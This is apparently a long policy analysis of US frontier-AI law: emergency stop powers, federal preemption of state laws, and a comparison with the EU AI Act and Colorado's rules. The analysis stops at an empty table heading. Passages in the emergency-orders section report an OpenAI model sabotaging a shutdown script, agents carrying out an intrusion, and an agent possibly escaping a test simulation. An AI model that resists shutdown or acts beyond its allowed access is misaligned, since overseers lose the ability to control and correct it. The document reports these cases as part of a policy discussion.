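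An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act could make the developer take down the files and stop hosting the model. The order would also cover modified versions, but would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. A stranger who had downloaded the model in February could probably keep sharing it.

The AI Kill Switch Act would do even less, because no incident has occurred. If one occurred, the department could order a cloud company large enough to meet the Act's revenue test to stop running the model for customers, but it couldn't switch off a copy on someone's own computer.

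Export controls would probably fail too. The Harvard Law Review notes that the rules exempt widely disseminated software, and many copies would already be abroad.

A victim could eventually sue the developer, but would have to show that the attacker had used this model and that the developer should have foreseen the misuse. The threat of a lawsuit might have made the developer more careful in January, but it would not help recover the copies in April.

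The case for a strict check is much stronger before a developer publishes a model's weights than before it launches a hosted service, because it can't recall weights once they are public. A law could require a developer to offer a frontier model as a hosted service for, say, three months before publishing its weights. Researchers would then have time to find problems while the developer could still withdraw the model. But outsiders would wait longer for weights they need for some kinds of safety research, and three months wouldn't reveal every danger.

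### The dispute over a power to stop models

Opponents argue that a stop power would discourage innovation, because a company could spend billions of dollars on a model and lose it to a mistaken order. Anthropic made a similar argument in June, saying that recalling models over narrow ways around their safeguards would "essentially halt all new model deployments". This is a good argument against a vague or very low threshold, but a weaker one against a statute with clear criteria, because the government has shown that it will act without such a statute. Anthropic itself supports a power to block unsafe models if the process is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

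Limited orders would also do less harm if they turned out to be mistaken. If the danger comes from a model's ability to write attack code, the government could restrict that ability and leave the rest of the model available. The Kill Switch Act would have officials consider moving essential services to an older model, which matters if hospitals or utilities come to depend on the newer one.

Political misuse is a more serious objection. Anthropic had been in dispute with the administration for months before the June export letter, and a judge had thrown out the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply chain risk, according to Geo News' *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models* (2026). There is no public evidence that the letter was retaliation, but Lutnick gave no reasons for it, so outsiders couldn't easily tell whether it was.

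The FRONTIER Act's written findings, expiry dates and reports to Congress would make retaliation harder. But the president can fire the Commerce Secretary, who can choose the hearing officer and doesn't need the agreement of the department's AI security chief. Congress could improve the bill by letting a judge review a provisional order within a week.

A Secretary could also abuse the power by not using it against a favoured company whose model is dangerous. The bill gives nobody a way to force the Secretary to issue an emergency order. It could at least require the Secretary to explain to Congress, in writing, any decision not to act on a verification organization's referral.

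Supporters of a stop power argue that AI can cause harm too quickly for courts to deal with it afterwards. Emergency orders can also come too late. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) found that a computer worm called Slammer infected more than 90% of the vulnerable machines on the internet within ten minutes in January 2003. An official couldn't read a technical assessment in that time, let alone give a developer notice. Similarly, Hugging Face had stopped the July intrusion before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible.

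Emergency orders are better suited to slower dangers, such as a model that could help someone build a weapon over several months. For faster dangers, the developer needs controls that work without waiting for the government and that the model cannot interfere with. In May 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit, reported that OpenAI's o3 had sabotaged a shutdown script in 7 of 100 trials, even when it was instructed to allow the shutdown. The test was artificial, and the model was able to edit the script. A developer can avoid this weakness by putting the shutdown switch on a separate system, and an inspector can test the switch by using it.

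## Whether federal law should override state law

The only binding safety duties on frontier developers come from state laws, and Congress could override them with one clause in a federal statute. Many lawmakers who agree that these companies need rules disagree about whether states should continue to set them.

### Floors, ceilings and conflicts

The Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes a valid federal law prevail over a state law that clashes with it. Lawyers call this *preemption*.

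In *express preemption*, Congress specifies in a statute what states may not regulate, and courts decide how broadly to read the wording. In *conflict preemption*, a state law is overridden even without such a clause if nobody can obey both laws, as when a state orders a company to publish a report that federal law orders it to keep secret. A state law is also overridden if it obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve, which is harder to judge. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver sued Honda for making a car without an airbag. The Supreme Court ruled against her because federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of restraint.

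An express clause in a federal law can set a *floor*, which states may exceed, or a *ceiling*, which they may not. The federal minimum wage is a floor, so a state can make employers pay more. Federal rules on nutrition labels are mostly a ceiling, so a state can't make food companies print a different label. If Congress required incident reports within 72 hours, a state could still demand them within 24 hours under a floor but not under a ceiling.

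### Attempts to override state laws since 2025

The first serious attempt to override state AI laws came in May 2025, when the House passed a tax and spending bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of them for ten years. The Senate tied the moratorium to broadband funding, then voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it. Even Sen. Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it. The moratorium offered no federal rules in place of the state laws, so the vote is weak evidence of how senators would treat preemption combined with federal duties. Cruz was negotiating a bill of that kind a year later.

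Supporters tried again with the annual defence bill and failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In November 2025 Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard", as Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, notes. On 11 December he signed Executive Order 14365, which attacks state laws without waiting for Congress. Farmer (2026), in *Executive Order On AI Policy Sets Up Likely Litigations*, lists the tasks it gives to federal officials:

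- The Attorney General must set up an AI Litigation Task Force to sue states over their AI laws.
- The Commerce Department must identify "onerous" state laws and make those states ineligible for some federal broadband money.
- The chair of the Federal Communications Commission must start a proceeding on a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models.
- The chair of the FTC must explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make models "alter their truthful outputs".

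The order does not preempt any state law, as Farmer points out. Only a federal statute, or a regulation that Congress has authorized, can do that. The task force can still argue that a state law burdens interstate commerce so heavily that the Constitution forbids it. That argument became harder to win after *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs even though nearly all of the farmers affected were in other states.

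The funding condition applies to the money left in a broadband programme after states have paid for building networks. Under the Constitution, conditions on federal grants must be unambiguous, related to the programme's purpose and not so harsh that a state has no real choice. A duty to report stolen model weights seems to have little connection to rural broadband, though the order tells Commerce to explain how a patchwork of AI laws could undermine the programme.

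On 20 March 2026 the White House published a non-binding legislative framework that asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On 1 July the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement, under which federal law would override a state law like Colorado's AI Act "to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

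The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy and civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. EPIC seems right about this policy statement, because it isn't a binding rule and a court would decide for itself what the FTC's statute means. Even if a court accepted the theory, it would hardly affect the three frontier laws, which require companies to publish and report information but don't regulate how models answer.

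No court appears to have ruled on whether federal law preempts a state AI safety law. xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's act, but the state replaced it in May 2026 before any judge ruled. The March decision in xAI's California case was about speech, trade secrets and vagueness. On 29 November, Broadband Breakfast still listed as an open question whether the task force or the FTC's theory would lead to a ruling before Congress passes a statute.

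### Utah's HB 286

Political pressure may have worked better than litigation, at least in Utah. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, wrote HB 286 to cover developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations. Those earning at least $500 million a year would have had to publish a safety plan and, for popular chatbots that minors might use, a child protection plan. The bill would also have required incident reports within 15 days and let whistleblowers sue.

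On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and considered the bill "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that the sponsor, Fiefia, withdrew it. The two accounts may describe the same event.

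The letter had no legal force, and it is unclear how many senators it persuaded. Fiefia still beat a sitting state senator in the June Republican primary, by 69.5% to 30.5%, and he plans to reintroduce the bill in the coming session.

### Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act

The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026). Its sponsors said it would "federalize" the three frontier laws, with state attorneys general helping to enforce the new federal standards. It would also have preempted AB 2013, California's training-data law, according to the *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). Sacha Haworth, who runs the advocacy group Tech Oversight Project, said the draft "replaces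 a state floor with a federal ceiling" (*The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Washington Examiner).

Section 9 of the July bill is narrower. According to the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, no state could "adopt or enforce" a law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

- disclosures about catastrophic risk;
- outside audits and verification of how a developer manages catastrophic risk;
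- incident reports to government.

States would keep their generally applicable laws, rules for people and companies that use AI, protections for minors and control over their own purchasing. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, this change persuaded Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had criticised the June draft, to back the bill.

The preemption in Section 9 has no expiry date, and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objected to this in July in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. Keith reported that on 1 December Fiefia criticised a three-year provision in the bill, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Fiefia was probably thinking of the June draft, which he had opposed in a letter with other state lawmakers. The sponsors had by then replaced that draft's broad, temporary ban with a narrow, permanent one.

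#### Illinois's audits under Section 9

Suppose Congress enacts the July text on 1 July 2027 and a developer asks a court to block Illinois's annual audit duty, which starts in 2028. The court would have to answer four questions:

1. Does the duty apply to an "artificial intelligence developer"? Yes, because the bill's definition includes any company that trains or owns a model.
2. Is it in one of the three areas? Yes, because an outsider would audit how the company manages catastrophic risk.
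3. Does an exception save it? No. The duty targets AI developers specifically, and it isn't a rule about users, minors or state purchasing.
4. Is it a "new" obligation? Probably, but the bill doesn't define the word.

Illinois would mainly argue that its 2026 law isn't "new" in 2027. The developer would answer that the bill stops states from enforcing such laws as well as adopting them. Rep. Trahan's office also names SB 315 as one of the laws the clause is aimed at. A sponsor's summary doesn't bind a court, but the developer's reading seems more natural, so the bill would probably override the Illinois audit requirement. Deleting the word "new" would remove most of the doubt.

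The loss of state audits would matter most for companies that federal law wouldn't require to hire an auditor. The profitable software company discussed earlier, for example, earns enough to count as large under Illinois law but spends too little on AI to count as large under the FRONTIER Act. Section 9 would end its state audit requirement, and the rest of the bill would not replace it with a federal one.

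#### What else the clause would reach

ARI's president, Brad Carson, complained that preemption would start at once, while the market for licensed verification organizations would take years to develop. He is right about the timing, but no state requires an adequacy assessment now, so nothing would be lost during that wait. The gap in frameworks is more serious. From 1 July 2027, California could no longer enforce SB 53's framework rule, but large developers would have until 1 July 2028 to publish a federal framework, so for a year no law would require them to have a safety plan. Congress could close the gap by letting each state duty continue until its federal replacement takes effect.

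ARI also warned that courts might apply the clause to AI products that endanger patients and consumers. This is plausible because the incident-reporting area includes "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" without requiring a catastrophe or a frontier model. If a state ordered the developer of a hospital triage system to report cases in which the system gave dangerous advice, the developer could argue that Section 9 blocks the order, although the state could still require the hospital to report them. A court might limit the clause to frontier models because its heading says "Frontier AI Incident Reporting", but Congress could easily put that limit in the text.

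The clause lists disclosure, audits and incident reports, which are fairly mild duties, but strangely omits the duty to take reasonable care or to keep an unreasonably dangerous model off the market. Read literally, it would let California revive the toughest part of SB 1047 while stopping it from enforcing SB 53's publication rules. Developers would then argue that conflict preemption applies because a state ban obstructs the balance Congress chose between benefits and risks. The clause also omits whistleblower protection, so California's rules against retaliation would probably survive.

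### The floor in Trahan's rewrite

Trahan's outline of 19 November would change Section 9 to "floor preemption". The federal bill would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force.

Under this approach, the Illinois audit requirement would probably remain in force wherever it goes further than federal law. The full text of the rewrite isn't public, so the table is based on the assumption that it keeps the July bill's thresholds and audit duty.

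| Company | Illinois audit, without preemption | Federal audit | Result under Section 9 as introduced | Result under the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software company: $600 million annual revenue, $500 million AI spending over three years | Yes | No | No audit | Illinois audit |
| Leading developer: $20 billion annual revenue, $30 billion AI spending over three years | Yes | Yes | Federal audit only | Federal audit, plus any stricter Illinois requirements |
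| Start-up: $60 million revenue and $1.2 billion AI spending over three years | No | Yes | Federal audit | Federal audit |

The leading developer's case is less certain than the table suggests. If the federal and Illinois audits are equally strict, the Illinois duty is neither more protective nor weaker, and the available descriptions of the outline don't cover that situation. An auditor could probably write one report for both governments, so whether federal law overrides the Illinois duty would matter more legally than for safety.

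It will often be hard to tell which law is more protective. California's ban on misleading statements covers more than the July bill's, for example, but the federal penalty can grow every day. A court could compare the laws part by part, keeping California's wider ban and adding the federal penalty where both apply, or compare them as a whole.

Congress has used two methods to let states exceed federal minimum standards. Federal health-privacy rules let a state provision stand if it is "more stringent", and they define that term. For car emissions, the Clean Air Act requires California's standards to be at least as protective as federal standards in the aggregate, and California needs a waiver from the Environmental Protection Agency. In June 2025, President Trump signed resolutions cancelling three of those waivers. A federal minimum standard for AI would be more secure if Congress defined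 "more protective" in the statute and left disputes to the courts, so that no administration could void a state law by refusing permission.

### The cost of different state laws

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, makes the best-known economic argument for preemption. In November 2025 its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that overriding state AI laws would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from companies adopting AI faster and becoming more productive. Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate is based on CCIA's own assumptions and isn't independent.

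Almost the whole result therefore depends on how much state laws slow adoption. If the true effect on tax revenue is half of what Wagener assumes, the total falls to

$39 billion + ½ × $561 billion ≈ $320 billion,

and if state laws barely affect adoption, it falls to about $39 billion. The estimate also concerns state AI laws in general. CCIA counted 131 enacted in 2025, and of the three frontier laws only SB 53 had been signed when it published the estimate. The $600 billion is a poor guide to what the FRONTIER Act would save, because that bill would leave most of the others alone.

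A better test is to look at what a large developer would have to do differently in each state.

| Duty | How California, New York and Illinois differ | What a company could do |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether the law applies | Same compute and revenue thresholds | One calculation |
| Safety framework | Similar duty; Illinois's starts in 2028 | One document, with state additions |
| Incident reports | Same definition; California allows 15 days, the others 72 hours | Report everywhere within 72 hours |
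| Outside audit | Only Illinois requires one | One audit a year |
| Ownership information | New York requires it | One extra filing |

None of these differences forces a company to break one state's law to obey another's. After an incident, it would have to send similar reports to four state offices, two of them in Illinois, but that is a small burden for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. The audit would cost more, but the FRONTIER Act would also require one, so preemption wouldn't save most of the leading developers that money.

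Matt Schruers, CCIA's chief executive, gave a stronger example of conflict at the panel Keith covered. Some states require online services to check users' ages, while others restrict the personal information companies would need for the check. That could be a real problem, but the FRONTIER Act wouldn't solve it because Section 9 expressly preserves state rules on age verification. Schruers also said that differing rules burden small businesses most. This is probably true of many AI laws, but the heaviest duties in the frontier laws apply only to large companies.

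The industry's case could become stronger if more states legislate. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, and Lau and colleagues think states may move faster than Congress. So far legislators have mostly copied one another, and even Fiefia's Republican bill used California's figures. Complying with twenty state laws that each define "loss of control" differently would be much more expensive than complying with three that share a definition. Congress could prevent this by writing common definitions and a single reporting form, while still letting states add duties.

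### States as experiments

Fiefia calls the states "laboratories of democracy", a phrase that goes back to a 1932 opinion by Justice Louis Brandeis. It means that a state can try a policy at its own risk and others can learn from the result.

The similarity of the three frontier laws keeps compliance costs low but makes it hard to learn which rules work best. The laws share their thresholds and their definition of an incident, so comparing them can't show whether another threshold or definition would work better. The same few companies are subject to all three, and a developer that improves its safeguards for Illinois will also improve the model it sells in Ohio, which leaves no unaffected group for comparison. If serious incidents fell in 2029, it would be hard to tell whether Illinois's audits contributed.

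States can still learn whether a rule is practical. Illinois could find out whether there are enough competent auditors and what they charge, and New York could find out whether developers can file useful reports within 72 hours. Most of this evidence won't be available until 2028 or later. If Congress passed Section 9 in mid-2027 as introduced, it would end the audit experiment before the first audit.

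The states have been more useful to Congress as drafters. The federal bills took their compute threshold and their requirements for published frameworks and incident reports from state laws. According to Hendrix, the law firm DLA Piper observed that the June draft appears to draw on all three. Congress might have had less to work from if the 2025 moratorium had passed.

### Who should set the rules

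Schruers says that companies want a consistent national approach and that preemption "for its own sake" isn't the goal. Some members of Congress also cite competition with China. Rep. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, warned against "falling behind China through a patchwork of fifty different state laws", according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. The three existing frontier laws are weak evidence for that warning because they don't stop anyone from training or releasing a model.

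Leading developers now also ask for national rules. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, one of them, apparently OpenAI, published a blueprint in June for "reverse federalism", under which Congress would adopt the main provisions of the California, New York and Illinois laws and then preempt the states. This would set a national standard, which is more than the 2025 moratorium offered. But it would also stop states from going further, so any stricter rules would have to come from Congress, which has not yet passed a frontier safety law.

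State legislators of both parties object mainly to that. In June, 203 of them from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze, warning that the technology industry would "weaponize such a provision in court", Broadband Breakfast reported. Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and let states deal with children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. Section 9 divides the work in much the same way. He could reasonably accept that division once federal duties exist and still insist on his own bill until then.

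EPIC's executive director, Alan Butler, would accept a strong national law. He wants Congress to match the best protections in state law and let ordinary conflict preemption resolve direct contradictions. The July bill meets that standard in some areas. Its audits cover start-ups that Illinois's don't, and it requires a report of stolen weights even if nobody is hurt. It falls short in other areas, since its rule on false statements is narrower than California's and it doesn't protect employees from retaliation.

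Legal scholars disagree about who is responsible for regulating AI. Arnold and Amdur (2026) argue in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here’s the Mistake to Avoid* that Congress must take the lead because AI is central to national security and foreign relations. The institutional case for this is good. A state can't test a model against classified information or negotiate with China, and the strictest large state can in effect set policy for the whole country, because a developer is unlikely to train a separate model for each state. Rubenstein (2026) argues in *The Myth of Inevitability* that unless Congress acts, states have a political opening and a moral duty to protect people.

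These positions are largely compatible. Congress can lead on emergency orders, classified testing and common definitions without first cancelling state duties. A federal floor seems the better choice for now, because nobody knows how well the federal system would work and existing state laws cost large developers little. The case for a ceiling would be stronger after a few years if the federal duties were in force, the audits had proved reliable and state laws had started to conflict. Congress could schedule a review for then.

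A floor is politically difficult because it gives the industry less of what it wants from a federal law. Jung, of the libertarian-leaning group TechFreedom, argues that preemption will require bipartisan compromise. Any bill must also survive a veto, and Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, sees that as a chance for light-touch regulation. Democrats may refuse a ceiling, and Trump may refuse a floor. Butler didn't expect a bill to become law within a year, and Fiefia wasn't confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive one in that time. New York's and Illinois's laws take effect on 1 January.

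## How the US approach compares with rules tiered by risk

Congress and the states disagree about who should regulate frontier developers, but their legislation applies to mostly the same companies, based on compute and money. The European Union based its AI Act mainly on what people use a system for, then added separate rules for powerful models. Colorado adopted similar rules based on use but abandoned them before they took effect.

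A *risk-tiered approach* sorts AI into classes by danger and sets heavier duties for the more dangerous classes. Nobody can measure danger directly, so a law has to sort by something easier to observe:

- the *use* of a system, so that software for ranking job applicants has more duties than software for sorting holiday photos, even if both run on the same model;
- the *capability* of a model, so that one able to help build a weapon has more duties, whatever its customers do with it;
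- the *size* of its developer, measured by revenue, spending or staff.

Ranking risk by an AI system's use can give the opposite result from ranking it by capability and size. A small company's hiring tool ranks high by use but low by capability and size. A leading laboratory's unreleased model ranks high by capability and size but may not have a use yet.

### The EU AI Act's tiers by use

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. It has four classes of use, though the lowest has almost no rules.

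*Prohibited* uses include social scoring, building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately copying photos from the internet, and reading employees' emotions at work. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, added bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. A general image generator can fall under these bans if users can reliably get such material from it and the provider hasn't taken reasonable precautions. The bans apply to selling, supplying or using a system, so a company may still develop a model that can make such images.

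A *high-risk* system is either a safety component of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or intended for a sensitive use listed in the Act, such as employment, education, credit or law enforcement. A *provider*, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, must manage risks, check its data, keep technical documentation and design the system so that people can oversee it. It must also assess the system against these requirements before selling it. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems such as face recognition may currently need an outside assessor, so the provider of a hiring tool does its own assessment.

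The *transparency* class covers chatbots and systems that generate text, images or sound. Chatbots must make clear that the user is talking to a machine, and generated content must be marked as such. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, a scholarly introduction to the Act, adds that people must be told when a permitted system reads their emotions. Everything else, such as a spam filter, is *minimal-risk* and is subject to almost no requirements.

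The boundaries between risk tiers depend on what an AI system is for. Under the July amendments, AI that stops lift doors from closing on a passenger could be a safety component, while AI that only shortens the wait for the lift would not be. This summer, the European Commission, the EU's executive, was still consulting on how to classify high-risk systems. It published its draft guidelines at about the same time as the amendments, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

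| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; Commission enforcement against developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on abuse material and non-consensual intimate images; marking of output from systems already on sale before August |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models already on sale before August 2025 |
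| 2 December 2027 | Duties for listed high-risk uses, originally due in August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, originally due in August 2027 |

The amendments took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to start, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The EU said it delayed those duties because the technical standards that companies needed were late, as were many of the national authorities that would supervise those companies.

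The delay also gives companies an odd incentive to rush their launches. A company that sells the first copy of its hiring tool on 1 December 2027 can keep selling that version to new customers without meeting the high-risk duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly, while a rival that launches a day later must comply immediately. The advantage may not last, because companies update AI products often.

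### The separate track for powerful models

The first draft of the AI Act in 2021 had no rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers added them after tools like ChatGPT spread, because a model that serves many purposes doesn't fit into a list of specific uses.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high impact capabilities", according to *Article 51* in the Commission's online edition of the amended text. It classifies such a model as having *systemic risk* and places more duties on its provider. The 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example fell 4% short of the American threshold, but it used almost ten times as many operations as the European threshold.

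The European threshold is also more flexible. A developer can argue that its model isn't among the most capable despite the computing used, and the European Commission can designate a model that used less computing because of its abilities or reach. The Commission can also raise or lower the threshold, while the FRONTIER Act would let officials only raise theirs. The Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act* says the 10^25 figure is under review.

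All providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Some exceptions apply to open-source models. If a model poses systemic risk, the provider must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces the article that sets out these additional duties, which cover risks from a model's development as well as its sale and use.

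A developer can follow the *Code of Practice* to show that it meets these duties. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* explains that a developer that doesn't sign must find another way to show that it complies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

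The Code's safety chapter resembles the American frontier laws. A signatory writes a framework, decides in advance how much risk it will accept, and tests each model for dangers that include weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. But the signatory sends the framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers, and publishes summaries only where they are needed to assess or reduce the risk. The Code therefore gives a regulator more to check than California's law does, but gives the public less to read. In both systems, the developer largely sets its own limits on risk.

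Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself, and require its developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, that is $600 million. The FRONTIER Act's maximum penalty for one violation would reach that sum after 600 days if the developer broke the reporting or audit rules, and after 60 days if it defied an emergency order.

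The July amendments also gave the AI Office responsibility for most AI products that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model. The office can inspect the developer's premises in the EU and impose daily penalties if the developer refuses to cooperate.

The Commission doesn't appear to have announced any fine or withdrawal under the rules for general-purpose models by early December. Four months is short for an investigation of this kind, so the lack of penalties is weak evidence about compliance. Enforcement will also depend on staffing. In the amendments, lawmakers call on the Commission to give the AI Office enough permanent experts, which suggests they were worried about a shortage.

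### Colorado's experiment with tiers by use

In May 2024, Colorado passed the closest American equivalent to the EU's rules for high-risk AI. The law covered AI that made, or was a substantial factor in, *consequential decisions* in areas such as jobs, loans, housing, insurance and health care. Companies that built or used such systems had to take reasonable care to prevent *algorithmic discrimination*, meaning unlawful differences in treatment or impact. Most companies that used them also had to run a risk-management programme and complete a yearly impact assessment.

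The Colorado AI Act never took effect. The legislature postponed it from February to June 2026, and Governor Jared Polis signed its replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May. According to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), the new law drops the duty to prevent discrimination. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) reports that it also drops the impact assessments.

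Colorado's new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies when automated tools "materially influence" a consequential decision, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). A company using such a tool must tell people beforehand, keep records for three years and explain decisions in plain language. People can correct wrong information and ask for a human review. These details come from *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law and Replaces 2024 Rules* on Particle.news, a news aggregator, but they fit the law firms' accounts.

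Critics called the 2024 law too broad, too costly for local businesses and unclear about what it required, according to the law blog Byte Back (2026). Goodwin also points to the Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws and the EU's decision to delay its own AI rules. A bipartisan committee recommended the changes, and even Robert Rodriguez, the Senate majority leader who sponsored the new bill, called the old law "pretty aggressive" (CBS News, *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026)). The state also faced lawsuits, and a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April, though such an order doesn't decide whether a law is valid (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026)).

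The replacement shifts work from companies to individuals. Suppose a hiring tool passes 30% of male applicants and 20% of equally qualified women. The women's rate is two-thirds of the men's, well below the four-fifths that American employment law traditionally uses as a warning sign. A rejected woman who asks for an explanation might learn that the tool gave her a low score for experience. She can challenge that score, but her own file doesn't show that the tool passes women at a lower rate. The yearly assessment was meant to make the employer look for such gaps. Ordinary discrimination law still applies, and a court could use the employer's records, but someone would first have to suspect a problem.

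Colorado's reversal shows how hard it was to keep political support for broad rules tiered by use. No company ever had to comply with them, so there is almost no evidence from Colorado about how well they work.

### The FRONTIER Act's tiers by size

The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) also calls the FRONTIER Act "risk-based", with tiers that depend on the size of the developer. So Congress's choice is more about what to base tiers on than whether to have them.

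The bill uses training compute as a rough measure of capability to decide which models matter. Most of a developer's duties then depend on its finances. Suppose two companies train identical models and each spends $12 billion on AI development over three years. One earns $4.9 billion in that time and the other $5.1 billion. Only the second would need a licensed organization to judge whether its safeguards are adequate. The first could enter the top tier by selling more subscriptions to an old model, even though the model would be no more dangerous.

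Rep. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who co-sponsored the bill, defends this design as a way to cover only "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models. That argument supports the spending test better than the revenue test.

Some parts of the bill do depend on risk. According to the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, a licensed organization would decide how often to report on a developer based on how severe its risks are and how they are changing. Emergency orders could apply to a frontier developer of any size, but a small developer would face no outside assessment that might show an order was needed.

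The EU instead uses company size mostly to reduce duties and fines. Small and medium-sized companies can use a simpler quality-management system. For most breaches of the high-risk rules, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of revenue, whichever is higher for a large company and whichever is lower for a small one. A small company with €10 million in revenue would pay at most €300,000. This spares small companies much of the cost without assuming that their products are safe.

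### Three cases

#### A hiring tool built on a small model

Suppose a start-up with 20 employees trains a model with 3 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens. By the earlier rule of thumb, that takes

6 × (3 × 10^9) × 10^12 = 1.8 × 10^22 operations.

This amount of training compute is below the EU's guideline for general-purpose models and less than a five-thousandth of the American threshold. The start-up sells the model as a tool that scores job applicants.

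The EU classes the tool as high-risk because of its purpose. From December 2027, the start-up would have to document and test the tool, manage its risks and register it before selling it, while employers would have to supervise it and tell applicants about it. In the US, no frontier law applies to the tool, but an employer in Denver would have to follow Colorado's notice law from January, and discrimination law applies nationwide.

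The FRONTIER Act wouldn't change this, because it sets no duties for such a small model and its preemption clause leaves states free to regulate how employers use AI.

#### A frontier model used only inside its developer

Suppose a leading developer with $20 billion in annual revenue finishes a model trained with well over 10^26 operations. Its staff use the model to write code and run experiments for the next one, but nobody outside the company has access.

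The EU's rules mostly begin to apply when a company places a model on the EU market. The original text of the *EU AI Act* (AGORA, 2024) exempts research, testing and development before that point. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* says that the duties also apply to a model used internally if it supports processes essential to a product or service for others, or affects the rights of people in the EU.

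The model would probably count if the developer used it to screen messages in a chatbot that it sells in Europe. The answer is less clear if the model only helps build a successor. The Commission could argue that this work is essential to a future product. The developer would reply that the exemption covers research on future products, and this argument seems stronger.

However, a developer that plans to release a model in Europe must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the compute threshold, which can happen during training. The Code also calls for signatories to consider risks throughout a model's life. The Commission may therefore know about a model before its release, but a developer that never plans to sell its model may have no obligations under the EU rules.

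American law goes further here. California's SB 53 requires the developer's framework to cover internal use, and the developer must regularly send the state a summary of the risks. It must also report critical safety incidents, which the state defines narrowly. The FRONTIER Act would add audits, an outside judgment on the safeguards, and a federal power to restrict the model's internal use.

This is a serious weakness in the EU's approach, since the incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed in 2026 all happened during testing. The Act covers tests "in real world conditions", but defines these as planned tests outside a laboratory or simulation. It is unclear whether a simulated test would count if the agent escaped from the simulation.

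#### A frontier model released to the public

If the same developer releases the model in Europe and the United States, it must follow both sets of rules. In the EU, it must give the Commission a detailed account of the risks, and the Commission can order it to change or withdraw the model. In California, it must publish a transparency report and follow its published framework, but no state official can order the model off the market simply because it is dangerous. New York's rules will apply from January, and Illinois will require an outside audit from 2028.

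| Case | EU AI Act | Current state law | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text |
|---|---|---|---|
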